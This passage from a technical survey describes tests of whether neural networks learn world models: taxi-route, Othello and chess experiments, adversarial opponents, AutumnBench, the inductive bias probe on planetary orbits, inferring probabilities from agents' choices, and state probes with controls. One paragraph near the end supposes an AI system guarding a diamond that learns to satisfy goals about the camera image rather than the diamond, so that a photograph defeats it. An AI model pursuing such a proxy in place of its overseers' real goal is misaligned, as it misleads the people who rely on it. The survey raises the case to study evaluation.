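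- Boundary precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really is legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

The guesser accepts everything after either L or R, so its recall is 0 out of 3. A short-memory model uses only the last two moves and rejects a third consecutive disk in the same column. It correctly accepts RR after L and rejects it after R, but it accepts LRR and RLR after either, so its recall is 1 out of 3. Its own boundary contains only RR, so its precision is 1.

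The distinction test averages these scores over many pairs of different states. The compression test uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so any continuation that the model accepts after one history but not the other is a mistake. On the small board, LR and RL both leave one disk in each column. RR is illegal after both, but the short-memory model accepts it after RL and rejects it after LR, so it fails. The guesser passes because it treats all histories alike, so an evaluator needs both tests.

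### The street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried the tests on networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the network learned to predict the next direction. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

The researchers built three training sets. One used the shortest route for each trip, another used shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third used random routes. The table gives results for the best network trained on each set. For the last column, they replaced an average of one turn in ten with a randomly chosen legal turn and counted how many routes still reached the destination legally.

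| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

The ordinary test, which has no detours, hardly distinguishes these networks. At least 96% of each network's routes were valid, and the shortest-route network found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But the share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69% when detours replaced 1% of the turns, and to zero when they replaced half. The random-route network still completed 97% of its routes with half the turns replaced. It completed 51% when the researchers replaced three quarters of the turns, each time with the legal turn to which the network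 gave the lowest probability.

The random-route network's compression score also depended on the length of the continuations. It was 100% when the test used only the next turn and 50% when it used full continuations. The test is strict, since the network fails a pair of histories if just one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one history but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that each network's routes implied. They sampled 6,400 trips and used real streets wherever a route allowed it, adding a false street only when a route made an impossible turn. Even the random-route network's map had streets that ran east but were labeled "northwest", and others that would need flyovers across the blocks between. As a control, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional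 random errors in following a correct map don't explain the network's mistakes.

### Why random routes help

A driver taking the shortest route never makes a wasteful turn, so the training data lacks legal but wasteful turns as well as illegal ones. This gives the network little evidence for telling the two apart. Random routes include wasteful turns and visit places that efficient drivers avoid.

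A network can therefore also score low because it has learned to give good directions. It may assign a wasteful turn a probability below the 1% threshold even if its internal map contains the street. This explanation fits the detour results less well, because that test only required the network to continue with legal moves from wherever it was.

The amount of data may also explain part of the difference. The random set contained 4.7 billion symbols, compared with 1.7 billion for the routes with traffic and 120 million for the shortest routes. But the traffic network scored no better on compression than the shortest-route network, even though it was much larger and had 14 times as much data.

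Two models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the one trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When one move in ten was replaced with a random legal move, the championship model finished 5% of its games legally and the other model finished 97%.

The advantage of random data extends to language models that have already had extensive training. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 on planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order. Training on random sequences of valid actions generally taught the models the rules of these worlds more accurately than training on efficient plans. Random actions often undo earlier ones, which keeps the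 sequence near its starting point, so the researchers also tried sequences that never return to an earlier state.

An evaluator who can't choose the training data can still use random play as a test. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) trained networks on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. An answer counted as correct only if all 75 parts were right. The largest networks got at least 99.95% of positions right in new human games, and between 96.6% and 99.0% in random legal games of the same length. Random games usually last longer, and a network that scored 98.7% on random games of human length scored only 61.2% on full-length ones. The rules were the same throughout, so the near-perfect score on human games must have depended partly on the positions people tend to reach.

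### A wrong map or a lost position

A wrong turn can come from a bad map, or from a good map combined with a mistake about where the taxi is. Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute this in *World Modeling in Transformers*, based on the activations of a network trained on the random routes.

The researchers found a pattern of activation for nearly every intersection, and 99.4% of these patterns favoured exactly the legal turns there. The evidence about which streets connect which intersections is a little weaker. When they inserted the pattern for one intersection and fed in a legal turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most in 77% of cases and was among the top five in 93%.

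The patterns overlap because thousands of them share a small part of the network's activations. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger and lead to a turn that is illegal where the taxi is. This happened mostly on long routes, while the taxi was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. In that test, the destination was typically 32 moves from the starting point instead of 9. Strengthening the correct signal made illegal turns much less likely.

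The more distant destinations can't be the whole explanation, since Vafa and colleagues got similarly strange maps from trips like those in training. But Beckmann and colleagues also examined the compression test directly, using 146 pairs of histories. In every pair, the network's activations placed both taxis at the correct shared intersection, yet the network failed the test on 94 of the pairs. When they kept the histories the same and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

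A network may therefore fail a compression test because it lost track of its position partway through the continuation, not because it treated one place as two. The passenger ends up on an impossible route either way, but the difference matters to an evaluator because a network with a good map may be reliable on short trips, and its developers may be able to repair the position signal without teaching it the streets again.

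Developers can also change the training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can look up any earlier symbol, so training it to predict the next symbol doesn't push it to compress the history into a single state. They add a second task, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next symbol. They prove that if training succeeds perfectly at both tasks, the internal state contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. A simpler change is to train the model to predict several symbols ahead. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that this improved compression on the Manhattan routes.

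### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

The compression and distinction tests depend on the 1% threshold, which is somewhat arbitrary. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids the threshold by looking only at the move a model makes. It calls a model sound if its move is legal after every legal history in which the game isn't over, so a single illegal move after such a history shows that the model isn't sound. Soundness is a weaker requirement than full recovery of the rules, because a sound model needn't produce every legal move.

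They trained 24 chess models, using six sets of games and four training methods. Each model played Black in 1,000 games that began with openings from its own training data. White always played legally but tried, in the stronger attacks, to provoke an illegal reply. In the strongest attack, White calculated the probability of the model's most likely illegal reply to each legal move, then played the move for which that probability was highest.

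One of the models learned to predict the next symbol from 10 million random games, and 99.86% of its moves in ordinary test games were legal. The table shows how often it made illegal moves against each opponent.

| White plays | Games in which the model broke the rules |
|---|---|
| The legal move the model itself prefers | 17.2% |
| The legal move the model considers least likely | 51.6% |
| The move that most confuses a probe reading the board | 54.1% |
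| A random legal move | 67.3% |
| The move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 97.2% |

Part of the gap between 99.86% and these figures arises because each game gives the model many chances to make an error. If each reply had an independent 0.14% chance of being illegal, about 9% of games with 70 replies would contain an illegal one. The rest of the gap comes from the positions the opponent steers the game into. In about half of the failures under the strongest attack, the model declared the game over when it wasn't, and most of the others were illegal moves. Both break the rules, but a user who only wants legal moves might care less about a false ending.

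None of the 24 models was sound, and neither were another 24 with a different architecture. Having the opponent play the move the model rates least likely, like the forced detours in the Manhattan experiment, was a weaker attack here than having it play random moves. An evaluator who had used only the least-likely-move attack would have thought the model much safer than it was.

The chess results also complicate the case for random training data. A model trained by next-symbol prediction on 16 million human games broke the rules in just under 40% of games under the strongest attack, far less often than the model trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its moves were leading games back to familiar positions, because it had learned to play good moves as well as legal ones. When they started games with 60 random legal moves, its failure rate rose to 86%. Random training data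 may still teach the rules better, but a low failure rate from familiar openings is poor evidence for or against that.

A failure rate of 97% measures how easily an opponent can find mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The rate matters most when something else will search for the model's weak points, as a planner does when it picks the plan with the highest rating. If a search finds no mistakes, the model may still have some that a stronger search would find.

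### New tasks after free exploration

All of these tests concern the next symbol in a sequence. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a procedure that tests knowledge of a whole environment and scores only what the agent does. The agent first explores the environment with no goal or reward, and can reset it any number of times. It knows what type of task will follow, but none of the details. It then gets a task in a changed version of the environment, or with a goal it hasn't seen.

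AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of growing plants. Each world has three tasks, for 129 in all. In one, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options. In another, a rule changes partway through and the agent has to report when. In the third, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement. Memorising one successful sequence of actions would help an agent little in the first two tasks.

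Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. People scored higher than the models in every environment and on every type of task. During exploration, resets made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, and people often repeated the same moves afterwards, as if checking a hypothesis. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. The models also tended to keep using the rules they had inferred during exploration, even after detecting that the test contradicted them.

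The comparison favours people, though. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, so on a pass-or-fail task people get full marks even if only five of the 20 succeed. Each model had one attempt. Warrier and colleagues chose the percentile because many online participants make little effort. That concern is reasonable, but the score describes a good participant rather than an average one. The results also don't show how current models perform. The procedure will probably stay useful longer than these scores, since an evaluator can write new worlds and tasks whenever the old ones become familiar.

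### Testing without the true rules

Each of these tests requires someone to know the rules. Vafa and colleagues needed the street map to find two routes to the same intersection and to recognise an impossible turn. Balogh and Jelasity needed the rules of chess to keep White's moves legal and to judge Black's. AutumnBench's designers wrote the programs that run its worlds. Nobody has a complete list of states and rules for a patient or an economy.

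An evaluator can still use part of the compression test if she can find two histories that she knows lead to the same state. Suppose a hospital's model reads a patient's record as a list of entries and estimates the chance that the patient will return within a month. Listing two old vaccinations in the opposite order, with their dates unchanged, doesn't alter the patient. If the model gives 70% for one version and 40% for the other, at least one estimate is wrong by 15 points or more, because the correct figure is the same for both. In general, if the two estimates are p₁ and p₂, the larger error is at least

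|p₁ − p₂| / 2.

The evaluator doesn't need to know the correct figure or which estimate is worse. She can also search adversarially for the pair of equivalent records for which the model's estimates differ most.

The evaluator needs to be right that two sequences of events lead to the same state. Two chess games can reach the same arrangement of pieces with different castling rights, and a model that treats them differently is correct. Giving a patient two drugs in the opposite order may also lead to a different state, so if the model's predictions differ between the two orders, they might reflect a real difference.

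The test doesn't require access to a model's probabilities. Vafa and colleagues gave language models sets of clues about where three people were sitting. Two different sets could leave the same arrangements possible, and the researchers asked whether a further clue was consistent with each set. GPT-4, now an old model, solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the seating, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures whether a model treats such equivalent sets alike. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) extends the approach to requests with no single right answer by measuring the consistency of a model's responses.

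The consistency test has to be paired with some version of the distinction test, because a model that gives every patient the same estimate would pass the consistency test alone. The evaluator can add a fact that she is sure raises the risk, such as a recent heart attack, and check that the estimate rises. She only needs to know the direction of the change. A model that passes both tests may still be wrong by a similar amount on every version of the record. A human simulator would also pass both if the person it imitates ignores the order of the entries and knows that heart attacks are dangerous.

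## Inferring the world model from how it extrapolates and chooses

The compression and distinction tests measure which symbols a trained network accepts next. An evaluator can also give the network a few examples of a new task and see how it predicts the rest. A few examples don't determine most of the task, so the predictions depend heavily on what the network learned in earlier training. If a system pursues goals, the evaluator can also learn from its choices, because choosing well between two goals depends on how likely the system is to achieve each one.

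### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe, a test based on how a network learns from a few examples. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's activations. By the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner suits some functions better than others. A network that has learned a particular world model should be biased towards functions that depend on that model's state.

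The evaluator first postulates what the state is, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board. She labels each possible state 0 or 1 at random, so inputs that lead to the same state share a label. Then she fine-tunes a copy of the network on a small set of labelled inputs and records its predictions for other inputs. She repeats this many times with new random labels and a fresh copy of the original network. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

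She doesn't mark the predictions right or wrong. The labels are arbitrary, so the examples can't determine the label of a state that doesn't appear among them. She looks instead at whether the predictions follow the state. If m(x) is a fine-tuned network's prediction for input x, the two measures are

- respecting state: R = P( m(x) = m(x′) ), over pairs of inputs in the same state
- distinguishing state: D = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) ), over pairs in different states.

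Both are averages over all the fine-tuned copies.

One of the test worlds is a line of five positions. Every sequence starts at position 1, and each symbol moves the position left (L) or right (R) or leaves it unchanged. The sequences R and RRL end at position 2, while RR and RRRL end at position 3. Suppose the evaluator fine-tunes on other sequences that end at these two positions, then tests on these four. The table compares a network that tracks the position with one that uses only the last move. When the two positions have different labels, the second network can't fit the examples, so assume that it predicts whichever label is more common for each last move.

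| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Tracks position: R, RRL, RR, RRRL | Looks at last move: R, RRL, RR, RRRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The network that tracks position always gives R and RRL the same label, and does the same for RR and RRRL, so its R score is 1. Its D score is only 0.5, because the coins give the two positions the same label half the time. No network that follows the labels could do better on average. The last-move network gives same-state pairs the same label half the time, so its R score is 0.5. It gives different states the same label in 12 of the 16 comparisons, so its D score is 0.25.

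The published table rescales both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, though a sentence in the paper's appendix reverses the scale, apparently by mistake. The natural rescaling is 2R − 1 and 2D. The network that tracks position scores 1 on both, and the last-move network scores 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second. A network that always predicts 0 would score 1 for respecting state and 0 for distinguishing it, and one that guesses at random would score the reverse. The evaluator therefore needs both measures, as with the compression and distinction tests.

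### Accurate orbits and poor forces

The main experiment with the probe concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also make Newton's step.

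They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had up to ten planets, and the network received only their positions at regular intervals. On new systems, its predicted positions had an R-squared above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. A high R-squared is easy to reach here, because planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would give one above 0.998. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of the repeating rule, and still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

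Two orbits almost never have exactly the same state, so the researchers used a continuous version of the probe. The state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels were linear functions of it. They checked whether the fine-tuned networks gave similar predictions for similar states, using a simple model with direct access to the state as the standard. The networks often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

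They also tested force directly. After fine-tuning on the correct force at 1% of the points in our solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces badly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems, then ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. The search returned a different false law for each sample. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. When they gave the true state to a simple method that copies the most similar known cases, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

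The comparison favours the simple method, which was given the masses. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, so a network can't infer it from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two labelled forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. In another version, they pretrained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and got equally poor results.

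The five formulas are good evidence that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law. They are weaker evidence that the network contains five different laws, since all five came from the same fine-tuned network. If its predictions followed no simple formula, a search for one could easily return a different formula for each sample.

A smaller test covered three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. Each received the positions from five solar systems and ten force values per system, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their other predictions were poor. These models are now old, and the test was too small to show much about language models in general.

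### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues compared transformers with four kinds of network that process a sequence step by step, testing them on the line of positions and on Othello. Every network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. On the line, the networks scored well on the probe when there were few positions, but their scores fell as the number rose to five. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, the lowest scores of any pretrained network.

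The researchers had to choose the Othello games more carefully. In a random sample, two games that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that only compared which moves the games contained would seem to track the board. The researchers therefore used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders.

They also fine-tuned the networks on three questions about the board, such as which player has more pieces. The table gives results for three of the five designs. Networks marked "none" started from random parameters instead of parameters trained on Othello games.

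| Network | Earlier training | Respects state | Distinguishes state | Accuracy on "who has more pieces" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | none | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
| RNN | Othello games | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |
| Transformer | none | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer | Othello games | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2 | none | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2 | Othello games | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% |

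Training on Othello games improved the transformer's accuracy by 20 points but didn't improve either of its probe scores. So the training taught it something useful about boards that the probe missed.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on the three questions. They combined the two scores into one ratio, respecting state divided by one minus distinguishing state, and give its correlations with performance as 0.46 to 0.97, but they omit the signs. When calculated from their published scores, the ratio's correlation with accuracy is negative for all three questions, reaching −0.96 for the one about pieces on the edge of the board. The untrained RNN has the lowest accuracy on the edge question but by far the highest ratio, about 23, because its nearly random predictions make the denominator tiny. The score for respecting state, used alone, correlates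 positively with accuracy, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8. It is therefore better to keep the two scores separate.

The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the evaluator uses. With 10 examples, the pretrained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it, while with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The scores are useful for comparing networks under the same conditions, but a score of 0.7 has no fixed meaning.

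If the networks don't extrapolate according to the board, they may use something coarser, such as the set of legal moves, which many boards share. Networks fine-tuned to draw the board often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the correct one.

The probe gave similar evidence. The transformer scored 0.63 at telling apart different boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. The other four designs showed the same gap on Othello, and all five showed it on the line of positions. Boards with the same legal moves may also look more alike, which could explain part of the gap.

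### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how its designers had set it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bins and given every bin its own token. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

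Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned to map its tokens to positions in space. The best linear map from its tokens to the true coordinates had an R-squared of about 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into a blurred cloud of points. Without a good map, a network can't calculate distances accurately, and Newton's law of gravity depends on distance. The network might store a better map in a nonlinear form, but Liu and colleagues showed that other settings produce a good linear one.

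They measured the effect of the number of bins with a simpler network that predicted a point moving back and forth along a line. If V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens, the error in the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, a designer who uses ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to get an equally good map. The gains from extra data also slowed in larger experiments.

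The network can instead be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when the network uses its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed it by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

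These changes still didn't produce Newton's law. What the network learned depended on its context window, the number of past positions it could use. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R-squared of about 0.998, and the force with one of about 0.9. With two positions, the R-squared was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues concluded that the network with the long window fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done, while the one with the short window predicts the next position from the force.

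The force result is less surprising in view of what the short window demands. If rᵢ is the planet's position at step i, a its acceleration and Δt the time between steps, then for short steps

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + a(Δt)².

A network that sees only the last two positions must compute the acceleration to predict the next one. The simulated star's mass was the same in every system, so the force on each planet was a constant times its acceleration. Vafa and colleagues had varied the masses, which made their task harder.

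The reply undermines any general conclusion that transformers trained on orbits can't learn forces. It also shows that a low probe score doesn't mean a network has only a jumble of rules of thumb. Given the star's mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and vice versa. A network that represents ellipses could therefore have all the information in Newton's state but arrange it differently. This wouldn't matter in the board version of the probe, which only tests whether two states are the same. But the orbit version used linear functions of Newton's variables, which could be hard for a network that represents ellipses to learn.

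The finding about the original network still stands, since its score on orbits did not reveal its poor force predictions. Liu and colleagues' results strengthen the case against relying on that score, because the network with the long window predicted positions better than the one that represented force more accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would perform better on unfamiliar systems. They found the forces by looking for them in the activations, which shows that the information is present, whereas the probe tests whether the network uses it on a new task.

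### Reading probabilities from choices

The inductive bias probe requires fine-tuning, but for an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach a goal), an evaluator may only need to watch what it chooses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of any sufficiently capable agent contain a model of its environment, and gives a procedure for extracting it.

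*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a simpler version of the procedure. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability p, and the door shuts again after each attempt. The evaluator gives the robot a goal with two ways to meet it. The robot can press a green button and then open the door on its next push, or press a red button and then fail to open it on each of its next k pushes. The chance of success is p the first way and (1 − p)ᵏ the second. A robot that maximizes its chance of success presses the button for the more likely outcome, so the evaluator needs to see only that first action.

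If p is 0.3, then three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343 and four have a probability of 0.240, so the robot presses red when k is 3 and green when k is 4. From these choices, an evaluator who doesn't know p can conclude that (1 − p)³ ≥ p and p ≥ (1 − p)⁴, which puts p between 0.276 and 0.318. Longer goals narrow the range: when green requires 10 successes in a row, the robot switches between 33 and 34 failures, and p must lie between 0.299 and 0.303.

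Richens and colleagues used a different pair of options, "at most k successes in a fixed number of attempts" and "more than k successes". As k rises, the agent switches from the second option to the first near the typical number of successes. They allow for agents that make mistakes. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If n is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle this well, the error in the extracted probability is at most

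√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, 100 attempts at the door require a goal of 201 steps, because each attempt counts as two steps and pressing the button adds one. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048. For an agent that does half as well as possible (δ = 0.5), the limit rises only to 0.065. Halving the limit requires goals about four times as long.

The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. If p is 0.001 and everything else stays the same, the error could be as large as 0.0033, more than three times p. An agent can therefore be very capable on such goals without an accurate estimate of how often a rare accident happens.

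The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. To open a door on the next push, an agent only needs to know which of its actions is most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect one-step agent put no limit on any particular probability. Longer goals reveal more because the agent has to weigh several successes against several failures, and its choice depends on the size of p.

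The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities don't change, and that the agent sees the whole state. Cifuentes extended it to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chooses between the two options by tossing a fair coin does at least half as well as possible, but we can't infer anything about a world model from its choices.

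Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With the longest goals, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.155 to 0.031 as the agents' experience increased. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. These agents planned with an explicit world model that was built in. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover such a model from choices alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent without a built-in model would learn one.

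### Choices in a changed environment

A model extracted this way describes the environment in which the agent has performed well. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can predict an agent's decisions when the environment changes. They assume that the agent has a causal model, chooses whatever is best according to that model, and is right about the effects of its decisions in the original environment. Even so, the observer often can't rule out any decision.

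Their example is an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. In the original environment, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. A patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients already have good blood pressure. The system now has to treat patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

Patients who already had good blood pressure and for whom A worked make up 20% of all patients. For B, the figure is 40%. The other 60% of patients had poor blood pressure, so nobody has seen how they would respond with good blood pressure. With the second drug, A could therefore work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and B for anywhere from 40% to 100%. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit everything observed so far. In one, A works for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In the other,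 A works for 80% and B for 40%. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so the system could choose either A or B.

Prediction becomes easier when the change affects few people. Suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and the patients in this group for whom B worked made up 70% of all patients, while those for whom A worked made up 50%. Even if A worked for all of the remaining 10%, its success rate would be only 60%, so the observer could be sure that the system won't choose A.

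Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, we can't rule out any decision it might make, however much of its earlier behaviour we have seen. Data about the new patients or observations from several environments can narrow the range of possible decisions, while weaker assumptions about the system widen it. If the system has learned to pursue a goal with no known connection to the one its developers measure, we can't predict its choices in the new environment from its past behaviour.

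They also considered whether a decision is counterfactually fair under the system's own model, meaning that the outcome would have been the same if the patient had belonged to another group. The system's behaviour can't settle this, because any behaviour fits both a model in which the decision is fair and one in which it is very unfair.

These limits are compatible with the theorem about general agents. Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities of the effects of the agent's own actions in an unchanging environment. They point out that these probabilities usually can't show which of two simultaneous facts causes the other. In the medical example, the second drug changes blood pressure directly, which none of the system's actions did.

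### When there is no true model to compare against

An evaluator can run the inductive bias probe without knowing any correct answers, because she makes up the labels herself. But she has to specify which inputs share a state. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing different candidates for the state, as they did with boards and sets of legal moves. For a patient or an economy, an evaluator could compare several proposed states and see which one best matches how the network extrapolates. The best match might still be wrong, or might leave out something that she hasn't noticed and the network hasn't learned.

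She could also run part of the probe on pairs of inputs she knows are equivalent, such as the patient records that list two old vaccinations in opposite orders. If the fine-tuned copies often label the two records differently, the network is treating an irrelevant detail as important. This could reveal a problem that a single consistent answer would hide.

Extracting probabilities from choices has a more awkward requirement, because the error bound depends on δ, which compares the agent with the best possible agent. The evaluator can't calculate the best possible performance without the true probabilities. She could estimate the agent's success rate by letting it attempt the goals many times. But if she can watch the robot push the door hundreds of times, she can count how often the door opens and doesn't need to infer the probability from the robot's choices.

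Richens and colleagues describe a version that avoids this problem. If the evaluator assumes that the agent chooses well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. She can partly check this assumption by asking about the same probability in different ways. In the door example, the range from the long goals fits inside the range from the short ones. If the long goals had implied 0.5, the robot couldn't have been choosing perfectly from a single estimate of p. Agreement would show that the robot's choices are consistent, but its estimate could still be wrong.

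The hardest cases involve facts that the evaluator can't observe. Cifuentes's extension covers agents that see only part of the state, but the goals must still refer to the true state. If they refer only to observations, an agent can choose perfectly without knowing the underlying world. This could happen with the AI system guarding the diamond if its developers trained it on goals that they checked through the camera. When offered a choice between goals about the diamond, it could treat them as goals about the video. The developers would then extract the probability that the camera shows a diamond, and a thief could keep that close to 100% by placing a good photograph of the diamond in front of the camera.

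## Looking for the state inside the network

The diamond's owners can't tell from the system's choices whether it tracks the diamond or only the video. If they have access to its activations, they can search them for information about where the diamond is. They can also change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Researchers have developed these methods mostly on board games and street maps, where they know the true state at every step.

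### Training and scoring a state probe

A state probe is a small model that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a fact about the state. To build one for a square in the board game Othello, an evaluator runs many games through the trained network and records its activations after each move. She labels each record by whether the square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. She then trains the probe on most of the records and tests it on the rest, without changing the network.

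The simplest kind is a linear probe. If x is the list of activations and W is a table of adjustable weights, its prediction is

softmax(Wx).

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer between the activations and the sums.

A probe's score means little without a baseline. In Othello games, always answering "empty" would get 53% of squares right. Empty squares can also inflate a score in chess. A probe that Balogh and Jelasity trained on one of their chess models read 95.5% of squares correctly, but only 88.1% when they excluded the squares it had correctly called empty.

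One control is to train the same probe on an untrained network, whose parameters are still random. Its activations carry some information about the moves because the network computes them from the moves. If the probe reads 73% of squares correctly from the untrained network, only accuracy above 73% on the trained network can be due to training.

Another control is to shuffle the labels. A linear probe with 512 activations and a constant term can fit almost any yes-or-no labels on 513 records, so the evaluator can't conclude anything from a perfect score on its training records. With shuffled labels, its accuracy on new records should fall to that of a constant guess. If it doesn't, the same games are probably in both the training and test sets. In a stricter version, called a control task, the evaluator tosses one coin for each of the 60 possible last moves and uses the result as the label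 whenever that move comes last. A probe can do well on this task by recognising the move and memorising the 60 results. If it scores 97% on the real board and 95% on the coin tosses, the evaluator has little reason to think the network represents the board.

The evaluator should also limit the probe's complexity. A short program can compute an Othello board from the list of moves, so if the activations store only that list, a large enough probe could do the same computation. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the network had computed the board.

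Comparisons between probes need controls as well. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on Othello and on a copy of the game with scrambled names for the squares. The probes for the two games seemed unrelated until they rotated one set to fit the other, which raised the similarity to 0.98 out of 1. But random probes reached 0.68 after the same treatment, so a similarity of 0.7 would have been almost no evidence that the probes were related.

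### Reading the Othello board

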